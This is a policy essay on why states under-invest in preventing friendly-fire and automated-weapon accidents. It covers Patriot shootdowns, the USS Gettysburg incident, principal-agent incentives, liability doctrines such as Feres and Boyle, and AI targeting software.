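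If the model predicts that a state buys whatever would protect its own troops, the prediction fits this case poorly. One reason may be that the model treats the state as a single buyer, while the services buy their equipment separately. A transponder on an Army tank protects its crew from an aircraft only if the aircraft can send the query that the transponder answers, so whether one service's equipment works depends on what the others buy.

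It is less clear that the United States spent too little. At $10 million per American life, the recent figure used earlier, a $1.14 billion system would have to save about 114 lives to pay for itself. That is more than three times the number of Americans who died from friendly fire in the Gulf War, and the system could have prevented only some of those deaths. This calculation leaves out the wounded, the wrecked vehicles and the damage to morale, so it does not prove the system was not worth buying. But the missing $918.5 million is weak evidence that the Army neglected its soldiers, especially if position reporting could prevent more of the deaths and also help win battles.

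### Blue Force Tracking in 2003

Position reporting did reach the battlefield. The most widely used version in the 2003 invasion of Iraq was an Army system of rugged laptops with satellite links, which both soldiers and Marines used. General William Wallace, who commanded the Army's main force in the invasion, called it "extraordinarily successful". He also said there were too few sets, because manufacturers had not had time to make more and the satellites could not carry the extra traffic.

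Air & Space Forces Magazine describes several other faults. A vehicle's own position updated within 10 to 15 seconds, but the positions of other friendly units could take several minutes to update. A tank moving at 40 kilometres an hour covers two kilometres in three minutes, so its marker on another vehicle's screen could be that far from its true position. The armed forces used as many as nine tracking systems, which often could not exchange information. The Marines had another network that depended on radio towers within line of sight, and fast-moving troops moved out of its range. Most pilots still relied on radio or their own eyes to locate friendly troops.

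Dependence on radio could be fatal. On the fourth day of the war, a Marine air controller who wrongly believed his unit was the farthest north called in A-10s on a company of Marines ahead of him. The pilots had a clear but mistaken instruction from the ground. Position reporting should prevent this sort of mistake, provided the controller or the pilot can see an accurate map.

A preliminary analysis found that friendly fire caused about 11 per cent of the 115 American battle deaths in March and April 2003, or roughly 13 deaths. Admiral Edmund Giambastiani, who headed the command responsible for joint training, said there had been fewer incidents than in 1991, even though air and ground forces had worked together much more. This is some evidence of progress, since closer cooperation creates more chances for forces to hit their own side.

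The fall from 24 to 11 per cent is nevertheless a poor measure of how well the new equipment worked. Both figures rest on few incidents, and one faulty missile caused a fifth of the friendly-fire deaths in 1991. The percentage also falls if the enemy kills more Americans, even when friendly fire kills just as many. Changes in the number of Americans present, the amount of night fighting or the quality of the investigations could affect it too. The figures again count only American deaths, which leaves out allies such as the two British airmen whom an American Patriot missile killed in 2003.

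Some officers prefer to compare friendly-fire deaths with enemy deaths. By that measure, the 1991 rate was well under 1 per cent, based on an estimate of at least 20,000 Iraqi dead. The Office of Technology Assessment thought this comparison made more sense in a war for national survival, when relative losses help decide who wins. It thought friendly fire's share of American casualties was a better guide in a war like the Gulf War, which the United States was almost sure to win. Neither measure counts civilian deaths.

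### Why marking friends does little for civilians

Most of the attention after 1991 went to systems that identify friendly forces carrying the right equipment. These systems do much less to distinguish civilians from enemies, because neither group answers an identification query or appears on the map of friendly positions.

How much this matters depends on how many civilians are present. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a gunner in empty desert faces 50 friendly vehicles with working transponders and 50 enemy ones. Any vehicle that doesn't respond is an enemy, so he can tell the two sides apart. In a town with 50 friendly vehicles, 10 enemy ones and 940 civilian cars, the transponders still identify the friendly vehicles, which protects them. But only 10 of the 950 vehicles that don't respond are enemies, so the chance that any one of them is an enemy is about 1 per cent, almost the same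 as before he checked.

Identification equipment can protect civilians too, but only if they carry it. Airliners carry transponders based on the military design, mainly so that air traffic controllers can locate them, and the signals also help armed forces avoid shooting them down. Nobody has a similar everyday reason to put a transponder in a family car or a farm truck, and an enemy could steal or copy one.

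Recognition by signature can protect civilians better, because a car does not look like a tank, but it helps much less when fighters drive ordinary cars. Similarly, identifying aircraft by their engines can distinguish a fighter from a transport, but not always a military transport from an airliner, because the military C-17 and the civilian Boeing 757 use the same type of engine. Maven's computer vision is also a form of recognition by signature. It could in principle learn to recognise civilians as well as targets, but only if somebody collects the examples and tests whether it mistakes civilians for targets.

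In 1992 and again in 1998, the Pentagon asked for systems that could identify friends, foes and neutrals, and it later explained that "neutral" included noncombatants. Yet the Army and Navy projects that GAO estimated in 1995 would cost more than $4 billion could identify only friends with compatible equipment. This fits the prediction that the gap in protection is widest where each measure serves one group. It does not prove that the Pentagon cared less about civilians, because recognising them is technically harder. A fair comparison would also include money spent elsewhere on preventing civilian harm.

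Better protection against friendly fire might even put civilians at greater risk. The Office of Technology Assessment observed that fear of hitting their own side makes commanders cautious, and that reliable identification would allow faster attacks and closer air support. That caution also gives bystanders some protection, at least where friendly troops are nearby. If the fear goes and nothing else restrains them, soldiers may fire sooner at anything they can't identify. But the office also noted that most soldiers would hesitate to fire at a target just because it had failed to answer an identification signal.

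Taking longer to shoot would probably have helped both American troops and civilians. Many of the friendly-fire incidents in the Gulf happened at night, at ranges where the Iraqis could not see well enough to shoot back. American crews in that position could have taken longer to check their targets, and the office suggested that stricter rules for opening fire might reduce total American casualties when US forces had such an advantage. The Army replied that speed keeps losses down and that soldiers cannot switch ways of fighting at short notice. It may have been right about its own losses, but the argument did not cover civilians, who would also have gained from the extra time.

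## Do states make automated weapons safe for their own forces?

If the care model is right, a state should repair a weapon that kills its own people. The Patriot, an American air defence system that can fire automatically, is a good test. It killed two British airmen and an American pilot during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and the US armed forces have had more than 20 years to correct the causes.

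A Patriot missile battery has a computer that classifies whatever its radar detects, for example as an aircraft or a ballistic missile. In semi-automatic mode the battery fires only if an operator approves, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. The Patriot works lower down, where the air is more crowded and mistakes are much more likely. When the Army first fielded it in 1984, crews had instructions not to use automatic mode. They used it against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991 anyway, because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for an operator to manage each step.

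### The two shootdowns of 2003

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the computer of a nearby Patriot battery classified the Tornado as an incoming anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They sent an identification query, got no answer, and fired at the aircraft.

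Several safeguards had already failed. The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered types from all over the world, not just those Iraq was likely to have, so a descending aircraft could meet them. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably a loss of power, that set off no warning in the cockpit. Coalition aircraft also used simpler, unencrypted codes, but the battery did not have them loaded. Its communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the crew depended on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and knew little about the surrounding airspace. The computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed if the crew had waited, but the Army had trained them to fire early and trust the system.

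Commanders then ordered batteries to keep their launchers on standby, to allow a second look before firing, but left the computers in automatic mode. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The officer directing the batteries told them, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley explains that the officer only wanted them prepared, but in automatic mode the first launcher to become ready would fire at once. One did, and the interceptor's seeker locked on to a US Navy F/A-18. UPI (2003) reported that its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, had named American Patriots among his top concerns in his last email home.

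The second shootdown happened despite a precaution commanders had introduced because of the first. Between the two shootdowns, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and fired a missile at it, but nobody was hurt.

Patriots fired at 11 targets in the war: nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, none of which did any damage, and two friendly aircraft. This complicates Michael Horowitz's argument that militaries want weapons that work. The Patriot worked at the task the Army most wanted it for, but it was still dangerous to friendly pilots.

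### Why nobody had fixed the faults

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that the encrypted identification system, Mode IV, had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. The panel said it "remains puzzled" that the fault had never attracted enough support for a robust fix. It also found that Patriot batteries, radar aircraft and warships shared information badly, and that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks better than this war, in which coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties.

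A failed identification in an exercise kills nobody, so the Army could see the fault many times before it caused a death, which may partly explain the panel's puzzle. During the war, about 60 batteries had perhaps millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft.

In *Machine Failing*, Ding (2024) blames the way the Pentagon buys software. Under the "waterfall" method, officials set the requirements at the start, a contractor builds to them, and soldiers try out the result near the end, when changing the design is slow and expensive. Tests had shown that a Patriot might mistake an aircraft for an anti-radiation missile, but nobody corrected the problem or added it to operators' training.

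Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, had warned the Army in 1992 against relying on automatic mode. He says that success against the Scuds made the Army complacent, and that it then reduced the training and experience of its crews. After the shootdowns, one of the Army's investigators told him that his old paper had predicted everything that happened. Hawley has an interest in this account because it vindicates him, but the Defense Science Board, which had not issued an earlier warning, also found that the identification problem was already known.

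So testers, pilots and a research psychologist had the knowledge, but other people controlled the contracts and the training schedule. It may also have mattered that none of the three dead served in the Army, which operated the Patriots.

### What changed afterwards

After White's death the Air Force, which had operational control of the batteries, barred them from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly to get permission, so in Hawley's view the order took the Patriot out of the fight. By luck, no more Iraqi missiles came. The order protected friendly pilots from the Patriot but left barracks without its protection from missiles. Either loss would fall on the state's own side, so a commander can't decide which to risk just from knowing that the state bears a large share of the cost.

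By 2017, the Army had made real but partial progress, according to Hawley. It had accepted that the computer is sometimes wrong and had added oversight of firing decisions. Trainees studied incidents like those of 2003 and learned to question the computer's classifications. But training was not much longer, and the Army still moved soldiers to other jobs before they became proficient. In tests of new software, crews kept making the same kinds of mistakes, especially when events departed from the script. Ding adds that the Army had upgraded the software and displays without changing how it develops such systems.

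The Army left crews undertrained for fourteen years, which is a long time for a weapon that has killed an American pilot. It fixed many of the problems it could solve by adding something to the existing system, such as an extra check or a new lesson. It made less progress on problems whose solutions would have disrupted how it promotes people or buys equipment.

### The USS Gettysburg, December 2024

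On 22 December 2024, in the Red Sea, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at two US Navy F/A-18s that were returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman. The two aviators in the first jet ejected just before the missile exploded. The other missile missed the second jet by about 100 feet. The cruiser's crew had mistaken the jets for cruise missiles fired by the Houthis, the Iran-backed movement in Yemen.

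The Gettysburg carries Aegis, the automated combat system also used by the ship that shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. The Gettysburg's captain, not the computer, decided to fire, and the Navy's investigators judged his decision neither reasonable nor prudent. But he was working with bad information. According to Air Force Times's account of the investigation, which the Navy released in December 2025, the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft had failed repeatedly for weeks, and the strike group had done almost nothing about it. Link 16, the radio network through which ships and aircraft share what they detect, had also deteriorated and went down for about three hours that evening. But the crew believed that both systems were working.

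The Gettysburg had little practice working with the rest of its group. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) says it had operated with the group on only seven of the previous 45 days. The Navy had also cut a joint exercise from ten days to two because it had too few refuelling ships. The Gettysburg took no part in planning that night's strikes on the Houthis, and its crew did not understand when or how the aircraft would return.

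When the jets came back, the watch was changing shifts, and a helicopter landing had reduced the ship's radar coverage. The identification equipment malfunctioned again, as did the radar on an aircraft that was supposed to help watch the sky. The jets appeared on the ship's screens as unknown contacts. Someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us," but the battle watch captain gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report.

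The Aviationist also reports that no mechanical failure contributed, which is hard to reconcile with that list of malfunctions. The Navy's own summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), blames poor joint training, weak backup aboard the cruiser and a lack of cohesion in the group, and does not mention the equipment. Yet the Navy spent $55 million correcting deficiencies in Aegis after the incident. That was less than the $60 million worth of another F/A-18 of the same model that it lost on that deployment.

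The Navy removed the captain within weeks, and the investigators recommended sending their report to dozens of units. The fleet commander, Vice Admiral George Wikoff, admitted he had failed to assess the accumulated risk. On paper, this is a stronger response than the Army's after 2003. However, the Navy blacked out many of the conclusions before publication, so outsiders cannot tell how much it has fixed. Air Force Times reported that the aviators were upset that nobody seemed to be acting to prevent a repeat.

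The Defense Science Board had warned that poor identification and poor sharing of information were problems well beyond the Patriot. Almost 20 years later, they contributed to a shootdown by a different service with a different weapon. Part of the difficulty is upkeep, since the Navy already owned the right equipment on the Gettysburg but had let it break down. Keeping risk low takes spare parts and practice every year, and both are tempting to cut when a ship is busy. The care model leaves out this upkeep, because in it a state buys safety once and the risk stays lower.

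### When an ally bears the loss

On 2 March 2026, during an Iranian attack on Kuwait, Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15E fighters. U.S. Central Command's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) blamed Kuwaiti air defences and confirmed that all six aviators survived. Ryan, in *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es*, relays reports from unnamed sources that a single crewed Kuwaiti F/A-18 fighter may have fired three missiles while Iranian drones were entering Kuwaiti airspace.

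The most recent account of the cause, *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026), reports that the US Congressional Research Service lists all three jets as friendly-fire losses. According to the article, the public record still does not fully explain the misidentification. Experts who studied images of the incident concluded that a missile from an F/A-18 had hit at least one of the jets.

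No investigation has established that AI played a role in the Kuwait incident. New Lines Magazine's *A 'Friendly Fire' Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) presented it as a warning about AI and suggested that a Patriot was the more likely culprit, but had no evidence that AI was involved. If a pilot did fire, nerves and poor coordination are more likely causes than AI. The Daily Beast's *Trump Humiliated by Allied Pilot* (2026) reports that one source told the Wall Street Journal the Kuwaitis were already on edge after an Iranian drone killed six American soldiers.

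The same article puts the cost of each jet at $31.1 million and of a modern replacement at about $90 million. The United States therefore lost aircraft worth about $93 million, and replacing them would cost about $270 million. Kuwait accepted responsibility, and it has good reason not to anger a country that helps defend it. But its only direct loss was the missiles it fired, so it bore a much smaller share of the cost than if it had shot down its own jets.

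In the Tornado case, the United States fielded the weapon and Britain suffered the loss. Britain could fix its own part of the problem, and the Ministry of Defence recommended that every aircraft confirm after take-off that its transponder was responding, and that the cockpit warning cover every kind of transponder failure. A press account held by the AI Incident Database reports that work began to fit all Tornados with new identification equipment.

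Britain had no control over the other half. Its inquiry found eight contributory factors, five of which concerned the Patriot, its crew or its rules. For those five, the inquiry could only send its findings to the Americans and ask British liaison officers to follow up. The American account, *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), attributed the misidentification to the Tornado's faulty transponder and reported that the Patriot crew had followed existing procedures. Both statements are true, but on their own they would have left the United States with little to fix. The US Defense Science Board was much more critical of the Patriot. Britain also had trouble getting American technical data in a usable format, which the Public Accounts Committee's *Select Committee on Public Accounts Twenty-First Report* gives as one reason the British inquiry took so long. Still,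 the ministry praised the US Army's cooperation, and an enemy or a neutral state would have received far less of it.

American commanders responded to the British deaths by putting launchers on standby. When an American was killed, the Air Force responded more drastically and took away the batteries' authority to fire. This difference is only weak evidence that the United States cared less about allied pilots, because a second shootdown in less than two weeks would have justified a stricter response whoever had died.

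### When the equipment fails at its own job

Automated equipment can also kill its users without firing at anything. In August 2017 the destroyer USS John S. McCain turned suddenly and hit an oil tanker off Singapore, killing ten American sailors. The ship had a computerised navigation system with touch-screen steering. According to Ding, the captain switched it to backup mode, which let sailors at different stations take over the steering, and the crew lost track of who controlled which propeller. The Navy had not consulted its own experts on designing equipment for human use. Sailors had already been switching off the touch screens to avoid turning the rudder by accident.

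Afterwards the Navy dismissed the ship's top officers and surveyed crews across the fleet, who overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls. In 2019 it announced that it would add physical throttles and simplify the touch screens. Ding objects that nobody held the system's developers to account, and says he has seen no evidence that sailors took part in the redesign. The second criticism seems a little harsh, since the sailors had asked for physical throttles. But he is right that the Navy could have learned their preference before the accident, which killed ten people.

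A more recent failure has led to less visible change. On 1 March 2026, radar and other defences missed the Iranian drone that killed the six American soldiers in Kuwait, and no alarm sounded. The Army's investigation concluded that "every effort was made" to prevent casualties and blamed nobody, according to Inquisitr's *Army assigns no blame in Kuwait drone strike that killed 6* (2026). A survivor, Major Stephen Ramsbottom, has asked Congress for an independent inquiry. The Army may be right, because small drones can be hard to detect, and in that case the deaths were residual harm that no reasonable spending would have prevented. But its conclusion also means that it does not have to change anything.

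### How strong is the incentive?

In these cases, the incentive to protect their own forces usually led states to act after an accident and seldom before one. The Patriot's identification equipment had failed in exercises, the Gettysburg's had been failing for weeks, and the McCain's crew were already working around their touch screens. In all three, the fielding state stood to lose its own people, but it made the larger changes only after a loss. A state that bears a large share of the harm may always respond to deaths and still not give warnings much attention.

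Faults can be fixed much faster when users encounter them immediately and the people who write the software can change it. During the evacuation of Kabul in 2021, the US Air Force planned flights with a tool built by Kessel Run, its own software unit. The tool began to fail as the number of flights grew, but its developers talked to users and made several repairs within 12 hours. Ding contrasts this with the waterfall method, though he notes that it was a single mission and that a mistake would have done less harm than a misfired missile. He also doubts that the Pentagon has adopted this way of working as widely as it claims.

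By the same logic, Ukrainian attack drones that fly their last kilometre without a pilot should improve quickly, since they presumably fail often and in front of the people who depend on them. But a fault that makes a system mistake a friend for an enemy may go unnoticed through years of peacetime flying and then kill someone in the first week of a war. Software that recognises targets could have both kinds of fault, and an army that quickly fixes its failure to spot tanks may overlook that it occasionally marks a friendly vehicle as hostile.

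Friendly fire still happens. *Friendly Fire Believed Responsible for Downed F-16 Near Iran* (Gordon, 2026) cites people familiar with an initial review who believe that an American fighter shot down a US F-16 off Oman on 4 December 2026. The military is still investigating. If they are right, American and allied forces have destroyed five US fighters in two years, and all nine aviators survived. We cannot tell whether the rate is better or worse than in 2003 without knowing how many flights took place.

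## Do the people who decide bear the costs that fall on their state?

When an American weapon kills American soldiers, the United States bears the loss. But a programme manager, contractor or commander decides how long to test the weapon, and that person may lose very little. Economists call this a principal–agent problem, in which one party relies on another whose interests are different. It could explain why the Patriot's identification faults persisted through so many exercises, even though the people at risk were mostly on the American side.

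The care model needs only a small change to allow for this. Let m be the fraction of the state's accident losses that matters to the official in charge, and c the fraction of the cost of safety work that matters to him. He then minimises

cx + mβp(x)H

and makes the same choice as a state whose borne share is (m/c)β. An official who cares a tenth as much as the state about both deaths and costs therefore chooses exactly what the state would. The trouble starts when one matters more to him than the other. In the earlier worked example with β = 1, suppose half the cost of testing matters to him but only a twentieth of the deaths. He spends about $18 million instead of $64 million, and the residual harm is $200 million instead of $20 million.

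The bias can also lead to too much caution. If accidents matter twice as much to the decision-maker as costs do, he spends $78 million, which is more than the extra safety is worth. The Air Force may have made this kind of mistake in 2003 when it barred Patriots from firing without permission, since the order left barracks exposed to missiles.

### One decision and five people

In this hypothetical case, an army is buying software to identify enemy armoured vehicles in drone video. Six more months of testing would show how often it mistakes friendly vehicles for enemy ones at night. The entries below are rough judgements of what each person stands to lose.

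| Person | If the tests delay the software | If the software kills its own side |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Later payment, perhaps a lost order | Reputation, future orders, possibly a lawsuit |
| Programme manager | A missed deadline on their own record | Blame, if they are still in the job |
| Commander | Troops who must fight without it | Their own troops, the mission, perhaps their command |
| Minister | Criticism for being slow | Votes or office, if the public blames them |
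| Soldier | More danger from the enemy | Their life |

The supplier and the programme manager have the most control over the tests. For both, delay is certain, while an accident is only possible and may come years later, when someone else runs the programme. The supplier might even earn money from the repair, since the government usually pays for it, as the Navy did with Aegis after the Gettysburg shootdown. The commander has much stronger reasons to care, but may know only what the programme office passes on about the software. Soldiers have the most to lose and little say beyond refusing to use the equipment, as sailors on the McCain did when they switched off their touch screens.

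### Why soldiers cannot sue the government

Lawsuits could in principle make the government pay for carelessness. The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the United States for negligence much as they would sue a private person. But in *Feres v. United States* (1950), the Supreme Court barred service members from suing over injuries "incident to" their service. According to *The Feres Doctrine* (2026), a brief from the advocacy group Pacific Legal Foundation, the rule affects about 1.33 million people on active duty and 770,000 in the National Guard and reserves.

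*Beck v. United States* (2025) shows how far the rule extends. An Air Force sergeant was riding his motorcycle home for lunch when a government employee, distracted by her phone, turned a van in front of him and killed him. Although she later said the accident was entirely her fault, the lower courts dismissed his widow's claim, and the U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear the case. Justice Clarence Thomas, dissenting, listed the three reasons the Court has given for the rule: the relationship between the government and its forces is a distinctively federal matter, the law already provides death and disability benefits, and lawsuits would draw judges into military discipline.

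The argument about discipline is strongest for weapons, because a trial over a targeting error could set officers against one another over their orders. The argument about benefits does not address safety. Benefits help the family, but the government pays them whether or not anyone was careless, and the money does not come from the budget of the programme that bought the weapon.

Abolishing the rule would change less than its critics might hope. The Act separately excludes claims arising from wartime combat, and it protects discretionary decisions such as selecting a weapon's design. Soldiers could therefore sue mainly over ordinary carelessness outside combat, such as botched maintenance. In 2019 Congress kept the rule but created a scheme to pay some victims of military medical malpractice. A similar scheme for weapons accidents could make carelessness expensive for a weapons programme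 without a trial, provided the payments came from the programme's own budget.

### When the supplier has to pay

A bereaved family can try to sue the manufacturer instead. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a Marine pilot had drowned after a helicopter crash in training. His father argued that the escape hatch should have opened inwards, but the government's contract required one that opened outwards. The Supreme Court created what lawyers call the government contractor defence, which protects a supplier from liability for a design defect under three conditions:

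1. The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
2. The equipment conformed to them.
3. The supplier warned the government of any dangers that it knew about and the government did not.

The reasoning is that nobody can sue the government for choosing the design, and a suit against the supplier would indirectly challenge that choice. Courts have added that suppliers would pass the cost of liability on to the government in higher prices. In the care model, this is an argument for liability, because a dangerous design would cost more and the programme office would see part of the risk in the price before buying. Without liability, the soldier's family bears that cost and the design looks cheaper than it is. Prices would reflect the risk poorly, though, if juries were erratic or only one company could make the weapon.

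The U.S. Supreme Court's *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026) limited this protection. Winston Hencely, a soldier, suffered severe injuries when a Taliban operative employed under Fluor's contract blew himself up at an American base in Afghanistan. The Army found that Fluor had failed to supervise the man. By six votes to three, the justices let Hencely's suit proceed, because the government had neither ordered nor authorised what Fluor did. They also repeated that *Boyle* generally gives no protection for a stock product, or for a defect that the specifications do not cover. Five days later, Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026) reported that defence contractors were poised to reconsider risk and contract pricing.

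Secrecy can end a case even where the defence might fail. The widow of Nathan White, a Navy pilot killed by a Patriot missile in 2003, sued Raytheon, which makes the system. Raytheon replied that the Army had known about the Patriot's limited ability to identify targets and had accepted it. In *White v. Raytheon Company* (2008), the U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts said that the family could have made an initial case from public information, but that Raytheon could not defend itself fairly without revealing state secrets. The judge dismissed the suit, so no trial tested Raytheon's claim that the Army had accepted the fault.

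Some judges have defended weak liability on safety grounds. In *Bentzlin v. Hughes Aircraft Co* (1993), heard in the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, the families of six Marines killed by an American missile in the Gulf War sued Hughes. The judge reasoned that liability would make manufacturers too cautious in wartime, and that soldiers would die waiting for weapons. The care model represents this cost of delay as d. He also thought the government could discipline a bad supplier by ending its contracts. That works only if another company can do the job and the officials who chose the supplier are willing to admit their mistake. *Hencely* casts doubt on his view that federal law bars such suits whenever they arise from combat, but it does not address the secrecy problem.

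### Software that changes after delivery

Suppose the army tests and accepts a supplier's targeting software, and three months later the supplier retrains it on new footage. The updated software finds more enemy tanks, but it also marks some friendly vehicles as hostile, and a crew dies. In the commentary *The Dual-Use AI Boom*, Koesters and Lemons, lawyers at Baker Donelson, argue that all three *Boyle* conditions are harder to meet for AI.

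Specifications for AI tend to describe what the system should achieve and leave the method to the supplier. In *Boyle*, the Supreme Court gave the example of a government order for an air conditioner that specifies the cooling capacity but not how to build it. The maker gets no protection in that example, and a requirement to find 95 per cent of tanks resembles it. Plaintiffs in a case about the V-22 Osprey argued that the Navy had approved only performance standards for a system connected with the effects of sand. Mondaq's *The Ninth Circuit Upholds Dismissal of Marine Helicopter Crash Suit* reports that they lost because the Navy had approved detailed specifications and top-level drawings. A trained neural network has no comparable drawing, and an official could approve its millions of numerical settings without learning how the software will treat a friendly tank. Meaningful approval would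 probably have to cover the training data, the tests and each update.

It is also difficult to show that the software conformed to its specification. It is easy to check whether a hatch opens outwards, but if the contract tolerates one mistaken identification in a thousand, a single death cannot show whether the software met the standard. The duty to warn covers only dangers the supplier knows about. Koesters and Lemons note that suppliers usually understand how their systems fail better than the government does, but a supplier that never tests its software on friendly vehicles at night has no duty to warn of any errors those tests would have revealed.

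Responsibility becomes harder to trace if the army retrains the software itself or several companies work on it. Skubisz-Gonzalez (2025), in *Has the law of products liability kept up with current military contractor practice?*, gives the example of the US Army's mixed-reality headset, whose contract was worth up to $21.88 billion. Microsoft developed the headset, and in April 2025 Anduril took over the contract and began fitting its own software to Microsoft's hardware. An injured soldier might not learn which part had failed, because confidentiality limits what the companies and the government must disclose.

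Contracts can leave the same gap. *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (2026) quotes an AI supplier's terms with the Pentagon, which require "rigorous verification, validation, and testing" before deployment in autonomous systems. The quoted clause does not specify who must do the testing or what error rate is acceptable.

One proposed remedy is strict liability, under which a supplier pays for the harm its product causes even if it took proper care. *War Torts Autonomous Weapon Systems and Liability*, a student note in the *Cardozo Law Review*, recommends a limited version for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, partly because they may keep learning. Courts would not have to decide how careful the supplier had been with each update. But the supplier might have to pay for an officer's misuse of the weapon. A case like White's could also still fail unless Congress dealt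 with state secrets as well.

*Boyle* probably protects suppliers of learning software less than it protected the maker of the helicopter hatch, though nobody can be sure until courts decide such a case. Suppliers could respond by asking the government to approve every update. Officials might then examine the risks more carefully, or they might approve the updates without closer review. Suppliers may also be liable even if no soldier is injured. Koesters and Lemons point out that a company that misstates its system's accuracy may be liable under the False Claims Act, which lets former employees sue on the government's behalf.

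### An inquiry that cleared everyone

Armed forces can still punish carelessness themselves, but only if their inquiries find it. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1995) describes a case from the last full day of the 1991 ground war. Five American engineers were waiting in Iraq beside a broken-down ammunition carrier. At about 2.30 am, part of an American armoured cavalry regiment crossed into another unit's sector without knowing where it was, mistook the engineers for Iraqis and opened fire. About seven minutes later, the squadron commander arrived and ordered his gunner to fire at a target nobody had confirmed. Corporal Lance Fielder died, and another engineer was wounded.

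The regiment began investigating itself within hours. Its investigator cleared everyone and overlooked an audio recording of the incident, which GAO later found. The regiment's parent corps ordered a second inquiry, whose investigator also cleared everyone. He did not discover that some of the attackers, including crew in the squadron commander's own vehicle, had recognised American vehicles before the fatal shots. He also wrongly reported that the engineers had not been wearing their helmets. An Army lawyer who reviewed the case suspected that this investigator would never have found anything unfavourable to the corps.

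The lawyer found negligence, and three of the regiment's officers received reprimands. The general in charge then withdrew one reprimand and kept the other two out of the officers' permanent files, which promotion boards read. But he left in place a milder reprimand for the lieutenant leading the engineers, who had not used the proper recognition signals. Several of the attackers received awards for heroism, based on statements that referred to enemy troops and hostile fire. GAO found no evidence that anyone had deliberately destroyed documents or intimidated witnesses.

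The people who ran the inquiries belonged to the organisation that stood to lose from an honest answer, so no conspiracy was necessary. AI systems could make this problem easier to correct, since software can record what it detected and when. But there was also an audio recording of Fielder's death, and it made no difference until someone outside the Army looked for it.

### Pressure from families, legislators and voters

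GAO looked for the recording because two senators had asked it to investigate. Families who have no case in court can still appeal to legislators, who can order audits, hold up promotions and cut budgets. This can take a long time. GAO reported four years after Fielder's death, and the Army had still not decided whether to revoke the awards. Careers can suffer much sooner when a failure is too public to hide. The Navy removed the Gettysburg's captain within weeks, but removing a captain does little to change the incentives of whoever let the ship's equipment decay.

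Ministers have more to fear from voters. In *War, Presidents and Public Opinion* (1973), the political scientist John Mueller found that American support for the wars in Korea and Vietnam fell by about 15 percentage points each time casualties rose tenfold, so early losses reduced support far more than later ones. If the same pattern held for small operations, 12 more casualties would lower support by about 5 points after the first 10, but by less than a hundredth of a point after the first 10,000. A government might therefore lose considerable support over one AI accident in a peacekeeping mission and almost none over the same accident in a major war, where it would probably use the software most.

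Later research suggests that casualties are only part of the explanation. Christopher Gelpi, Peter Feaver and Jason Reifler argued in *Success Matters* (2005) that Americans tolerate losses much better when they expect to win. But losses can still affect elections. In *The Electoral Cost of War* (2007), David Karol and Edward Miguel compared American states with different numbers of casualties in Iraq and estimated that about 10,000 dead and wounded lost George W. Bush nearly 2 per cent of the national vote in 2004, though he still won. These studies don't separate accidents from deaths by enemy fire, so they can't show whether voters are angrier when a soldier is killed by his own side's software.

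Autocrats have less to fear from elections and can hide deaths more easily. In 2015 Russia made military deaths during peacetime special operations a state secret. Benjamin Valentino, Paul Huth and Sarah Croco found in *Bear Any Burden?* (2010) that more democratic states lose fewer soldiers and civilians in wars between states. They attributed this to stronger forces, larger coalitions and ways of fighting that lose fewer lives. The finding is consistent with greater concern for soldiers' lives, but it does not show that democracies test their weapons better.

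Jessica Weeks argues in *Dictators at War and Peace* (2014) that an autocrat has good reason to fear defeat if a party or a group of officers can remove him, while one who personally controls those people often survives it. Either kind of leader might spend heavily to prevent AI failures that could lose a battle. But neither may have much reason to find out why an accident killed a few conscripts if it didn't affect the battle.

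## Who pays when foreign civilians are harmed?

Soldiers' families can press legislators for answers, and voters can punish a government that loses troops, but foreign civilians cannot apply either kind of pressure. When a strike kills them by mistake, they and their families bear the direct harm, while the state that carried it out loses a missile or a bomb. That state suffers more only if the strike has further consequences for it. Local people may stop warning its troops about ambushes, and some may join the enemy. Allies may refuse it bases or weapons. It may also choose, or be forced, to pay the victims.

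### Evidence from wars against insurgents

*The Effect of Civilian Casualties in Afghanistan and Iraq* (Condra, Felter, Iyengar and Shapiro, 2010) used military records and compared Afghan districts with similar past trends in violence. In an average-sized district, a typical incident in which international forces killed or wounded about two civilians led to roughly six more violent incidents over the next six weeks. The paper attributes this rise to people joining the insurgency for revenge, because it was local and took time to appear. The paper found no similar effect in Iraq.

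Two years later, *Who Takes the Blame?* (Condra and Shapiro, 2012) did find that insurgent attacks in Iraq rose after coalition forces killed civilians and fell after insurgents killed civilians. It compares Iraqi districts week by week from 2004 to 2009. They argue that civilians punish insurgents by giving information to coalition forces, and punish coalition forces by withholding it. But people's loyalties mattered too. Attacks did not fall after insurgents killed civilians in Sunni areas, where the insurgency was most popular, or rise after coalition forces killed civilians in mixed areas.

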